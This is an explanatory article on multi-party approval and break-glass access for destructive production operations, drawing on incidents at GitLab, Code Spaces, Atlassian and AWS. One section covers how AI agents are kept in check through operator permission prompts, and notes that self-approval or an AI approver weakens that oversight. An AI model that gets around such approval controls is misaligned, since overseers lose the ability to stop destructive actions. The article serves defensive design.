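# Multi-party approval and break-glass access for destructive production operations

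## What multi-party approval and break-glass access are

Multi-party approval is a rule, built into a computer system, that an action runs only after at least one person other than the requester has approved it. Organisations use it for the few operations that can do large and lasting damage, such as deleting a database or its backups. Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses the normal approval. The system logs its use, and somebody reviews the log afterwards. The name refers to fire alarms behind a pane of glass.

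The approval rule has several names. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists it as "dual authorization" or "two-person control". *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, uses the term "multi-party authorization" for the rule at Google, and Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization* covers the same control in backup software.

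### Deleting a volume

Suppose an engineer wants to delete a storage volume, a virtual disk that their company rents from a cloud provider. The volume holds a customer database and is part of production, the live systems and data that users depend on. Deleting it is a destructive operation, meaning any action that deletes, overwrites or shuts down production data or services.

Deleting a volume on Amazon's cloud, AWS, takes only a few steps, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026). The engineer first detaches the volume from the machine that uses it, since AWS will not delete an attached volume. The engineer then either chooses "Delete volume" in the web console and types the word "delete", or sends a single command with the volume's identifier. Unless somebody had already stored a snapshot (a copy from which the company can re-create the volume) or set a retention rule that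 sends deleted volumes to a recycle bin, the deletion is irreversible, meaning the company cannot undo it within the time and cost it can bear.

So far the engineer has acted alone. Under multi-party approval, the engineer is only the requester. The approver is a colleague who examines the request and consents to it, and the executor is the AWS service that removes the volume. Between the request and the removal there must also be an enforcement point, where the system refuses unapproved actions.

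The console asks the engineer to type "delete", but the command line does not. AWS's *Use DeleteVolume with a CLI* shows that the PowerShell tools, which send the same command, do ask "Are you sure you want to perform this action?", but the default answer is yes and a Force setting removes the question. Neither prompt is an enforcement point, because both are part of the engineer's tools and anyone can pick a different tool. The service itself refuses to delete an attached volume, but the engineer can detach the volume without asking anybody.

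### What a second person is meant to stop

The danger may come from an honest engineer who makes a mistake, an outsider with a stolen account, or an insider who means harm. Safeguards that don't take up a colleague's time can deal with some of this danger.

On 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab, which hosts software projects, were trying to resume copying data from the main database server to a standby. The repair required an empty data directory on the standby. One engineer wiped the directory on the main server by mistake, then noticed and stopped the command a second or two later, but around 300 GB had already been deleted. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates the loss at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The regular backups had been failing unnoticed, so the company used a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken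 about six hours earlier.

A confirmation box catches accidental keystrokes. It would probably have done little here, because the engineer believed the machine was the standby and would have answered yes, unless the box had displayed the server's name prominently. A second login factor, such as a code or hardware key used along with a password, would not have helped, because it confirms the identity of the person typing, which was not the problem. A colleague who read the command next to the server's name would have had some chance of catching the error, though one who had spent the same hours on the repair might have shared the mistaken belief.

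GitLab responded by working on better recovery and on making it clearer which server an engineer is on, rather than by requiring approvals. It said it preferred this to stopping engineers from running certain commands. This is a reasonable objection to multi-party approval as a protection against slips, because a slip does little harm if a company can restore its data quickly, so a second person adds little. But the objection holds only if the backups survive, and somebody who wants to do damage will go for the backups first.

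Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* describes such an attack on an invented company. The attacker phishes one backup administrator's credentials, then weakens the backup protections, deletes every backup, removes the vault that held them and deploys ransomware, all within 30 minutes. A confirmation box would not stop this attacker. A second login factor stops many such attacks because a stolen password no longer opens the account by itself, but it helps much less once the attacker controls a computer on which the administrator has already logged in. If the deletion also needs a colleague's approval, the attacker has to take over a second account or get the request past a person who may question it.

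The US cybersecurity agency CISA treats phishing-resistant login and multi-party approval as complements. Petri's *CISA Warns Attackers Abused Microsoft Intune to Wipe Devices in Stryker Cyberattack* reports that in March 2026 attackers with compromised administrator access used the medical-technology firm Stryker's own device-management software to wipe the firm's devices. CISA (2026) then urged organisations to adopt phishing-resistant login factors and, separately, to require a second administrative account's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices.

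Login checks and confirmation boxes don't stop an insider, who has a legitimate password and hardware key and will click through any prompt. The US Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* describes a case from February 2025. A Washington company that hosted data for federal agencies dismissed twin brothers during an online meeting. They immediately began deleting government databases, and deleted about 96 over several hours. In May 2026, a jury convicted one of them of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. An employer can reduce this risk by closing employees' accounts before telling them they are dismissed, but that doesn't cover an insider whom nobody yet suspects. Of these safeguards, only requiring another person's approval works against that insider.

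Requiring one approval from any colleague with access might not have stopped the two brothers in this case, because either could have approved the other's deletions. NIST suggests rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder. A company can also raise the quorum, which is the number M of approvals it requires from N eligible approvers.

Requiring a second person's approval does not fully protect against stolen accounts either. Barrett and colleagues note that in a large organisation the requester and the approvers usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several and supply the approvals too. They propose showing the request to the requester again on a separate, hardened phone and waiting for an acknowledgement. This protects against an attacker who controls many workstations, but not against an insider,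 who is holding the phone. They recommend combining the phone check with a second person's approval.

Multi-party approval assumes that the approver can judge the request. NIST's glossary defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. The approver must also be free to refuse. An engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at the desk, and Barrett and colleagues consider an approval system of little value if people cannot say no.

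### Approving access and approving an action

An approver can consent either to access or to a single, exactly specified action. With access, the requester can take on a role for a limited time and do whatever the role permits.

Microsoft's backup protection uses access approval. An administrator who needs to perform a protected operation asks to activate a special role, and a security administrator approves the request. The role expires after a set period. When the administrator attempts the operation, Microsoft's cloud checks whether they still hold the role.

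Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes how the data-storage company uses action approval. When an administrator submits a protected command, the database engine blocks it and returns an error with a request number. The administrator supplies a reason, and the approvers vote. If enough agree, the administrator has three days to resubmit exactly the same command, and the engine checks that it matches the approved one before running it.

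In the volume example, access approval means a colleague agrees to let the engineer act as storage administrator for an hour. The engineer can then delete the intended volume, or the one listed below it. Action approval means the colleague agrees to the deletion of one volume with one identifier, and the enforcement point refuses any other. In the GitLab accident, an approver would almost certainly have let the engineer onto the database servers to repair the copying, and the engineer could have made the same mistake a minute later. A request to wipe the data directory on db1 would have shown the approver that the engineer was on the wrong server.

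Action approval is therefore the stronger check, but it requires someone to define the action beforehand in a form that a colleague can read and the system can match. Barrett and colleagues favour it wherever such narrow commands exist. They reserve broad access approval for very unusual work that has no specific procedure.

### Enforced rules and instructions

Multi-party approval, in the strict sense, means that the system that executes a command will not run it without the required approval. Many teams have a written policy that nobody deletes production data without asking a colleague. If an engineer can skip the colleague and still delete a volume, that policy is only an instruction. It works on honest people who remember it, but a thief or a hostile insider will ignore it.

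Settings can reduce even a system-enforced rule to an instruction. By default, Snowflake asks for two approvals but also counts the requester's own approval if they are a listed approver. If an organisation lowers the minimum to one and leaves the other setting alone, a listed requester can approve their own request without anyone else. In Microsoft's system, a backup administrator who holds the wrong role on the approving side can approve their own requests. Microsoft also lets one person in a small organisation fill several roles if each role has its own account, which still obstructs a thief who has stolen one account but not the person who owns them all.

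The rule also has to cover attempts to disable it, or an attacker will turn it off first. Snowflake rejects any policy that does not require approval for changes to the approval settings, and Microsoft permanently includes the removal of its protection on the list of protected operations. Login settings raise the same problem. If an organisation has turned on the protection described in Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* for two-step login, a second top-level administrator must review changes to that setting.

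### Why an emergency route has to exist

Requiring a second person's approval can block urgent action when no approver is available. If a faulty program starts showing customers one another's records at three in the morning, while every approver is asleep, waiting for approval does more harm than letting the engineer on duty shut the service down alone. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* advises that the method may not suit operations that must run without delay, and NIST provides for an audited override when lives or an organisation's critical functions are at risk. The approval system can also break. Barrett and colleagues describe a bad update that makes it refuse legitimate users on a large scale, so someone has to bypass it to repair it. If an organisation provides no official bypass, staff may create their own, such as an administrator password kept in somebody's notes, which leaves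 no useful record. Because any bypass can be misused by accident or abused by thieves and insiders, organisations restrict who may use it and check each use. Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy*, for instance, requires a review within 24 hours.

### AI agents and permission prompts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands and calling tools. Its operator is the person who starts it and for whom it acts. Suppose the engineer tells an agent to clear out unused storage, and the agent selects the volume with the customer database. Before deleting it, the agent displays a permission prompt, which is a request for the operator to approve this one action, and the engineer clicks "approve".

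Only one person has taken part. The agent was working for the engineer, so the engineer approved their own request. This is more useful than an ordinary confirmation box because the engineer is checking the agent's choice and may notice a mistake. But if the engineer, like the agent, wrongly believes the volume is unused, nobody else is there to catch the error. An attacker with access to the engineer's account, or an engineer intent on sabotage, can also start an agent and click "approve".

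GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, applies this reasoning to its AI agent, Copilot. Copilot proposes changes as pull requests, which other people can examine before the project accepts them. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work doesn't count, so someone else has to approve the changes.

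GitHub requires only one person's approval for a different step, which is running the automated jobs that test Copilot's changes. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default they wait until somebody clicks a button to run them. The wait slows the work down, and *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove it.

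Software can now also act as an approver. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators may let Copilot's review count as one of the required approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. With it on, a project that requires one approval can accept an engineer's change that no second person has read. This is not multi-party approval, which requires another person, though it may be sensible for a correction to a help page. Snowflake does not let accounts that belong to programs approve its protected operations.

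## How the two-person rule reached production operations

Armed forces and banks required two people for certain actions long before companies ran databases. Computer scientists formalized the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, but for decades afterwards many engineers could destroy a production system alone.

### Nuclear weapons

Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons themselves. A lock does not stop a person who can open it, and the US Air Force guards against that person with what it calls the two-person concept. According to *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (U.S. Air Force, 2013), the concept is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon, so it covers honest mistakes as well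 as sabotage. Later Air Force rules (2020) aim only to minimise and detect opportunities for such acts.

The Air Force designates "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard at the entrance does not count as a partner for somebody inside. Staff must report a violation if anyone has had the opportunity to tamper while alone, even if that person touched nothing. By that standard, it would be a violation for an engineer to be able to delete a production database alone.

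The rules also contain an early counterpart to break-glass access. A crew may depart from the two-person concept when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of the weapon, and the 2020 rules require the crew to report it. Exercises do not count as emergencies.

The best-known version of the two-person rule is the launch procedure for Minuteman missiles. According to a history from the National Park Service, the two officers in the launch centre had to agree that an order was authentic and then unlock a red metal box that held two launch keys. Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life* shows a two-lock safe for the launch codes in 2015, which both officers had to unlock. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that the officers had to turn their keys in unison, in switches 12 feet apart, so that one person could not turn both. The launch also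 needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. Air Force Global Strike Command says this outside vote prevents a single launch centre from "going rogue".

The 12 feet of floor served as an enforcement point, so stopping a lone officer didn't depend on a written policy. The second officer confirmed that the order was genuine but had no say in whether launching was wise, which only the President could decide. The maintenance partner in a no-lone zone, by contrast, has to understand the task and notice when it goes wrong. A colleague who approves the deletion of a database has the same job.

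### Banks

Banks use a rule called maker-checker to guard against theft by employees and expensive mistakes. One employee enters a payment, and a different one confirms it before the bank sends the money. Unlike the missile officers, the two employees don't have to be in the same room or act at the same time, because the payment can wait for the checker. Approval for production operations later took this form.

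A bank can divide work by job, so that some clerks only prepare payment vouchers and others only issue cheques. It can also divide work by transaction, so that a clerk may do both jobs but may never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. Computer scientists call the second approach dynamic separation of duty. It lets a small office share work flexibly, but the system has to record who performed each step of each payment. An engineering team follows the same rule when it lets members approve one another's deletions but never their own.

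### Two keys in computing theory

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in computers, which included eight design principles. One was separation of privilege, the idea that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is better than one that needs a single key. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973, and illustrated it with safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. Different people or organisations can hold the two keys, so a thief who tricks one of them still cannot get in. The principle is broader than multi-party approval because any two separate conditions satisfy it, even a password and a hardware key that belong to the same person.

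Saltzer and Schroeder also considered a file that could be changed only if two users agreed. The ordinary sharing controls of the time could not support such a rule, so a programmer would have to build a "protected subsystem", a set of programs that alone could reach the data and that other programs could call only at fixed entry points. Only a few of the most advanced systems of 1975 tried to let users build one. Today's approval systems still use this design, and they also work only if nothing can reach the data without going through them.

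The banks' version of the two-person rule entered computer security in April 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on commercial security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had served the defence establishment by concentrating on secrecy and had neglected integrity, which means that data stay correct and change only in proper ways. The US standards bureau held the workshop that October to discuss integrity.

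Clark and Wilson took two practices from accounting. The first was the "well-formed transaction", in which users may change important data only through certified programs that keep the records consistent, for instance by matching every debit with a credit. The second was separation of duty. In a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. An employee who could do all four could order from an invented company and pay for goods that never came.

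To enforce this, the computer in their model keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and somebody must certify that the list separates the duties. They also held that whoever writes or certifies one of these programs should not be allowed to run it, at least on production data. An engineer who writes a clean-up script and then runs it on the live database breaks that rule.

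Clark and Wilson thought the dynamic form of separation would be very difficult to build. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, disagreed, citing a commercial product already widely used for financial transactions. The product enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty, but it met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers.

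These checks protected records from people who used the payment program, but an administrator could delete the disk that held the records without running the program or its checks. The people who operated the machines had to close that gap.

### Change boards and code review

One answer from operations was the change advisory board, which spread with ITIL, guidance on running computer services that the British government began developing in the 1980s. The board is a committee, often meeting weekly, that reviews proposed changes to live systems, including their timing, their risks and the plan for reversing them. It brings in other people's judgment, but usually approves a plan some time before the work. The engineer then carries out the plan with their ordinary permissions, and nothing checks the command they type against what the board approved. In the terms used earlier, the board's decision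 is an instruction unless the company connects it to an enforcement point.

Programmers developed a closer kind of checking. Michael Fagan described formal inspections of program code at IBM in 1976, and by the 2010s many companies had a colleague read each change before it went into the main copy of a program. The reviewer sees the exact text that will run, and the system that stores the code can block unreviewed changes. But these reviews don't cover the commands that engineers type directly into live machines. A company could require a review for a one-line correction and still let the same engineer delete the program's database without one.

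### Code Spaces and GitLab

Code Spaces hosted source code for other companies on Amazon's cloud. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduces the company's notice to customers that it was closing. On 17 June 2014, somebody flooded its servers with traffic, which happened fairly often. This time, the staff also found messages in their Amazon control panel, the web console where customers create and delete everything they rent. The messages gave a Hotmail address, and the person who answered there demanded a large fee to end the flood.

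The staff changed their passwords to take back the panel. The intruder, who had already created spare logins, saw what the staff were doing and began deleting things at random. By the time Code Spaces regained control, the intruder had deleted every disk snapshot, all of its file storage, all the templates for rebuilding its machines and several of the machines. The intruder had also deleted every volume that held database files and some or all of the backups the company called offsite. Customers could still export some of their code, but no backups of it remained. All of this took about 12 hours. Code Spaces could not afford the repairs and refunds, and ceased trading.

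The intruder never logged in to the machines, because that required private keys that the company had kept safe. But the intruder could delete the machines from the control panel without those keys. Code Spaces said it had no reason to suspect an employee, and did not explain how the intruder got in.

The company closed before it could make any changes, but a rule requiring a second person to approve deletions might have given staff the time they needed to lock the intruder out. Because the intruder could create new logins, and could perhaps have used them to approve the deletions, the approvers' accounts and the list of approvers would have had to be inaccessible from that panel.

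In January 2017, a GitLab engineer wiped the main database by mistake, thinking it was the standby. The trouble had begun when a troll reported a GitLab employee for abuse, and the employee's account was scheduled for deletion with all its data. GitLab blamed its abuse-report system, which made it too easy to overlook the details of the person reported. The deletion job and a burst of spam then overloaded the database, and copying to the standby stopped.

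Engineers tried to restart the copying late that evening. Their tool hung without any useful message because it always waited silently until the main server began sending data. The engineers did not know this, and after several attempts one of them suspected that leftover files were in the way and set out to clear them. A colleague who was absent that night knew how the tool behaved and explained it later. If that colleague had been the approver, they could have said that the deletion was unnecessary on any server.

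According to GitLab's first notice (2017), about 4.5 GB of the database remained. The site was down for some 18 hours, largely because the only usable copy was on slow disks. The nightly backups had failed because the backup program was made for an older version of the database. GitLab's mail system had rejected the warnings, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

GitLab began taking snapshots hourly instead of daily, set up a public page to monitor its backups, and planned to make one person responsible for the durability of its data. It argued that blocking a dangerous command would protect only against that command, not against disk corruption or other causes of data loss. These measures would not have saved Code Spaces, because the intruder could have deleted the extra snapshots too.

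### Zero Touch Prod

Google combined the checks on code and the checks on live systems in a programme called Zero Touch Prod. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) presented it at a conference in Dublin that October. Both were site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running. *Zero Touch Prod* begins with three ways such an engineer might cause an outage.

In the first, an engineer means to shut down a service in a group of machines that no longer serves users, but shuts down a live one by mistyping the name, pasting the wrong command or using the wrong window. In the second, a malicious engineer, or an attacker with an engineer's credentials, disrupts a service on purpose. In the third, an engineer writes a quick script to restart some servers and delete old data, and nobody reviews it. A mistake in a wildcard (a symbol that matches many names at once) makes the script run on every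 machine and delete other data too.

Google required every change to production to come from automation, be checked by software first, or go through an audited break-glass route. The conference summary by Czapiński and Wolafka calls the second of these routes "safe proxies". A safe proxy runs only a defined set of commands for a caller and can require approval for the risky ones. It resembles the protected subsystem of 1975, but the callers it restricts now include engineers.

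Part of the case for the rule was that even careful engineers are likely to cause a major outage once enough of them have access. A healthy team at Google had about 14 engineers who took turns on call, so 100 services meant 1,400 people with potentially dangerous access. If each has a probability p of making a mistake that causes a major outage, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such outage among n people is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, that is just under 1.4% for one team and more than 75% for all 1,400 engineers. The 0.1% was an assumption for illustration, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

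By the same formula, if approvers caught half of these mistakes, p would fall to 0.05% and the chance of an outage to about 50%. Halving the number of people with access would have the same effect. Approval by a colleague is therefore one of several ways to reduce the risk, and Google did not rely on it alone. Other safeguards don't take up a colleague's time. A software check can block a command to stop a service that still has users, which guards against the mistyped name. A cap on how many machines may change at once limits the damage from the faulty script.

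A malicious engineer is harder to stop. Google could make its systems run only software whose code and settings a colleague had reviewed, but one engineer could still shut that software down or roll it back to an old version with a known security flaw. A proxy in front of the service recorded and limited what the engineer did, but didn't require anyone else to agree. Czapiński and Wolafka then asked why Google required peer review for code changes but not for production changes. Their solution was to have the proxy hold a request until a colleague approved it.

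To estimate the benefit of Zero Touch Prod, Google classified a sample of its written outage reviews and extrapolated to the rest. It concluded that the programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages in scope, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it. These findings rest on Google's own judgment about what would have happened, and they cover the whole programme, with no separate figure for approvals.

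By 2022, approval by a colleague had become a fallback in at least one part of Google. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) described four ways for their privacy and security team to change production, in order of preference. The first was automation, and the second was tools that guide an engineer through a fixed procedure. If neither would do, an engineer could ask a colleague to approve one specific command. Break-glass access came last. Nobody on the team still had standing access to change production alone, meaning permission held whether or not a task needs it.

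The team kept approval for jobs that were too rare to be worth automating. For example, it periodically had to replace a few unusual sets of credentials. Automating this would have saved perhaps a couple of hours a year, so an engineer kept running the commands with a colleague's approval. After the team began enforcing the policy at the start of 2022, its use of individually approved commands fell by half compared with the year before. Beekley and Bird reported this drop in manual work, but not whether outages also fell.

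### Ransomware and the vendors

Few companies could build what Google built, and most had no approval system for their storage until vendors sold them one. Ransomware created the demand for these products. It encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key, but a victim with good backups can refuse to pay. Attackers responded by deleting the backups first, as in Microsoft's hypothetical example.

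Vendors began to build approval by a second person into their products. NetApp, which makes storage systems, added approval by several administrators in 2022 for operations such as deleting volumes and snapshots. Veeam added a four-eyes rule to its backup software at the end of 2023, and Microsoft introduced a version for backups on its cloud. Companies could now turn on a rule that had previously required their own engineers to put a proxy in front of every dangerous command.

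In June 2025, AWS applied the idea to recovery by launching multi-party approval for its "logically air-gapped" vaults, which keep backups isolated from a customer's other storage (AWS, 2025). The customer names a team of approvers in advance. If an accident or an attacker locks the customer out of the account that owns the backups, the customer can set up a clean account and the team can approve sharing the backups with it. The team uses a separate portal, so the customer can recover its data without the original account. Code Spaces, an AWS customer, had kept its backups where the intruder who took over its login in 2014 could reach them.

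## Deciding which operations need a second person

Requiring approval for every command would slow work drastically, and approvers would soon stop reading the requests. A company therefore has to choose which operations need a second person. One way is to list the administrative operations, rate each by how hard it is to undo and how much damage it can do, and assign each a rule that allows it, requires approval, or blocks it.

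### Rating each operation

An action's blast radius is how much it damages if it is wrong, which may be one volume or the whole company's data. The company in the volume example might arrive at these ratings:

| Operation | Can the company undo it? | Blast radius | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the volumes | Nothing to undo | None | Run |
| Delete a test volume | No | One test | Run |
| Restart one server | Yes, in minutes | One server | Run |
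| Restart all servers at once | Yes, in an hour or so | The whole service | Refuse |
| Delete a production volume that goes to a recycle bin | Yes, for a limited time | One database | Run |
| Delete a production volume with no other copy | No | One database | Ask |
| Shorten the time the recycle bin keeps volumes | Yes, but volumes may be lost first | Any volume deleted meanwhile | Ask |
| Delete every backup at once | No | The whole company | Refuse |

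Neither reversibility nor impact is enough on its own to decide whether an operation needs a second person. Deleting a test volume is irreversible but harmless, while restarting every server at once is reversible but takes the service down. Refusing the restart command causes little disruption, because the engineer can restart the servers in batches.

The order of the rules also matters. Huang and Zhou (2026) propose a similar scheme for AI agents in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. It applies prohibitions first, then lets listed low-risk actions run, and sends everything else to a person. An operation that nobody has classified therefore waits for approval. They warn that coarse ratings block safe actions and that very fine ones are hard to maintain.

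Monzo, a British bank, had about 6,000 operations to rate. Its *Humans who can RPC* (2022) explains that engineers occasionally send commands directly to the bank's internal services, for instance to investigate a fault. The security team used to keep a central list of permitted commands, but engineers easily forgot to register new ones. Now the engineers who write a command also choose its rule, in the same file. They can open it to all engineers or only to the team that owns the service, with or without requiring a colleague's approval. They can also lock it so that only an on-call security engineer can run it, with approval, during an incident.

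At Monzo, about half of the commands ended up requiring approval, a quarter were locked and a quarter were open to every engineer. These figures count each command once, however often it is run, so they don't show how often engineers had to wait. Teams can loosen their own rules without asking the security team. Monzo accepted that five simple options would give some people more access than they needed, because it expected engineers to grant too much access anyway if the scheme were complicated.

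Another approach is to rate kinds of access rather than single commands. Barrett and colleagues give this example, in which the risk is the damage that access could allow if the company granted it to the wrong person:

| Data | Read access | Write access | Infrastructure access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: open to anyone in the company | Low | Low | High |
| Sensitive: limited to groups with a business purpose | Medium/high | Medium | High |
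| Highly sensitive: no permanent access | High | High | High |

Infrastructure access means administrative control of the machines and settings underneath the data. It is high-risk even for public data, because whoever has it can get around the rules that protect the data. The table also covers leaks, so reading sensitive data rates at least as high as changing it. A company mainly worried about destruction would need to separate deletion from other writes.

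### Narrow commands and open shells

The company can rate a command only if it knows what the command can do. A shell is a text window in which an engineer can type any command to a machine, so the company can rate only the act of opening the shell and has to assume the worst about what follows.

Barrett and colleagues compare ways for a program to send a new settings file to a group of web servers. If the program logs in through a shell, it can also shut the servers down permanently, replace their software or read any data they can reach. A narrower option is a short script that accepts a settings file, checks it and restarts the server. Because the script can do nothing else, the company can rate it and an approver can understand a request to run it. But somebody has to write the script, and a company with many different tasks would need many scripts.

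Most staff at Google have no shell access to production machines, according to Google (2024). Teams with predictable tasks use narrow commands. Others send their commands through a safe proxy, which can check each command's arguments and how often such commands are running. Staff can list how much capacity a service uses immediately, but they need a colleague's approval to delete data or shut down a service.

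The proxy's rules can also be crude. An example policy from Google lets administrators run any command of the program that controls production jobs if a lead approves it. This rule is easy to write, but it would also delay harmless queries. Google counts mistakes in these policies among the drawbacks of proxies and supplies templates to reduce such mistakes.

Even a narrow command can do more than its users expect. In April 2022, Atlassian, which sells project-management software, set out to remove an obsolete app from its customers' sites. The deletion command accepted the identifier of either an app or a whole site, and deleted whichever it received. The team requesting the work supplied site identifiers by mistake. A colleague had reviewed the script, but concentrated on which command it called and how, and didn't check the identifiers. In 23 minutes, the script deleted 883 sites belonging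 to 775 customers (Atlassian, 2022).

Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had never automated restoring so many sites at once, and some customers waited up to 14 days. Separate commands for deleting an app and deleting a site would have let Atlassian set a stricter rule for deleting sites, and the app command would have rejected the wrong identifiers without anyone having to review them.

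### When approval is worth its cost

The rule "ask" is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a request is wrong, d is the chance that the approver catches a wrong request, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay.

Suppose one in a thousand requests to delete a production volume is wrong, approvers catch half of the wrong ones, and a wrong deletion costs $2,000,000. Approval then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $1,000 per request, well above its cost if each approval takes $100 in staff time and delay. With the same error rate, catch rate and approval cost, approval is worthwhile whenever a wrong operation would cost more than $200,000.

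Now suppose the company turns on a recycle bin, so engineers can restore the volume after a short outage and a wrong deletion costs only $20,000. Approval then saves $10 per request but still costs $100, so the company should drop it for this operation.

These figures are illustrative, and a company should replace the guess for d with measured catch rates if it has them. The same operation can need different rules at different times under this formula. If an outage costs $5,000 a minute, waiting one minute for an approver costs more than the $1,000 that approval saves on average.

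Requiring approval for many trivial operations can also tire approvers and make them miss more of the dangerous requests. If they then catch 30% of wrong requests instead of 50%, the benefit of reviewing each request to delete an unprotected volume falls from $1,000 to $600. That $400 loss is part of the cost of requiring approval for the trivial operations.

The formula works less well for attacks. A company can estimate p from past mistakes, but an attacker will choose the operation that does the most damage. The company may therefore want to require a second person for an operation even if its own engineers have never got it wrong.

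### Safeguards that can replace approval

The recycle bin is a form of soft delete, in which the system hides or disables data and keeps it for a set period before erasing it. AWS first offered it for snapshots and extended it to volumes in November 2025 (*Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). Restoring a volume from the bin also recovers changes made after the last snapshot.

Soft delete helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends. In the example above, suppose 10% of wrong deletions are noticed too late and cost the full $2,000,000, while the rest cost $20,000. The average loss is then $218,000, and approval saves $109 per request, so it is again worth its $100 cost, but only barely. Mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in data that people rarely use, such as an archive that an accountant opens once a year.

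A waiting period works in a similar way for encryption keys. Deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, so one small deletion can affect a very large amount of data. AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* waits 30 days by default, and the customer can shorten this to as few as seven. The key stops working immediately, so programs that need it fail while there is still time to cancel. After the wait, AWS deletes the key irreversibly. In November 2022, Atlassian (2022) announced a similar control that would suspend a customer's site for 14 days before deleting it. The site's administrators would see a warning and could ask for the site back.

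Deletion protection is a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. It reduces p by stopping slips and careless scripts. Like a confirmation box, it does little against an attacker or a mistaken engineer, since either can turn it off.

Attackers can also shorten a recycle bin's retention period before deleting anything. When AWS launched its recycle bin for snapshots, it suggested letting ordinary users delete snapshots while a designated administrator controls how long the bin keeps them, from a day to a year. AWS later let customers lock the retention rules against changes (*Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes*, 2022). Some backup systems have a stricter lock that nobody, including the top administrator, can lift before the retention period ends. Unlike approval, this protects against an attacker who has taken over every approver's account.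 But the company can't lift the lock either, even if it has stored something by mistake or has to erase a person's data.

A dry run is a simulated execution that shows what an action would change without changing it. It mainly helps people catch errors, so it works best together with approval. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), an account of work at Google, says that any system used by AI agents must offer a dry run so that reviewers can see the blast radius beforehand. In Atlassian's case, a dry run that listed 883 whole sites would have been much easier for the reviewer to question than a list of identifiers.

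Rate limits reduce the loss by giving people time to react. Atlassian's staff connected a customer's complaint to the script at 08:53, 75 minutes after the script started. At a limit of 20 sites an hour, it would have deleted about 25 sites by then, assuming a customer had complained as promptly. Starting with a small batch is less reliable. Atlassian had first run the script on 30 sites without trouble, because somebody had collected the correct identifiers for those sites before the mix-up.

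Rate limits can have bugs too, especially if they are part of the program they restrict. Barrett and colleagues suggest building the limiter separately and having each server refuse a change unless the limiter has issued a token for it. A bug in the program that makes the changes is then unlikely to disable the limit.

### The S3 outage of 2017

AWS chose to add a limit rather than require approval after one of its best-known outages. *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the company's account, describes how engineers were investigating a slow billing system for S3, AWS's file-storage service, on 28 February 2017. At 9:37 a.m., an authorised engineer ran a command from an established playbook to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more.

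Some of those servers supported the index of where S3 keeps every file in that region, and others supported the system that assigns space to new files. Both systems needed a full restart, which AWS had not performed in its larger regions for years. S3 did not fully recover until 1:54 p.m. Other AWS services that relied on S3 also failed, and for two hours AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public status page because the page's control panel depended on S3. An engineer who thought the command would only remove a few billing servers would have badly underestimated its blast radius.

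AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar safeguards. None of the changes it announced was an approval step. This was sensible because removing servers is routine at AWS. Asking a colleague to approve each removal would take a lot of time, and the colleague might easily miss one wrong input in a familiar command, whereas software can compare the remaining capacity with the minimum every time.

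AWS had chosen approval after an earlier accident. On 24 December 2012, a developer mistakenly ran a maintenance process on production data and deleted some of the records AWS uses to manage load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. The developer did not notice, and other engineers spent hours on the symptoms before finding the missing data. The service returned to normal almost 24 hours after the deletion. According to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012), a few developers had standing access, when each use should have required approval. AWS restored that requirement, which it said would have prevented the deletion.

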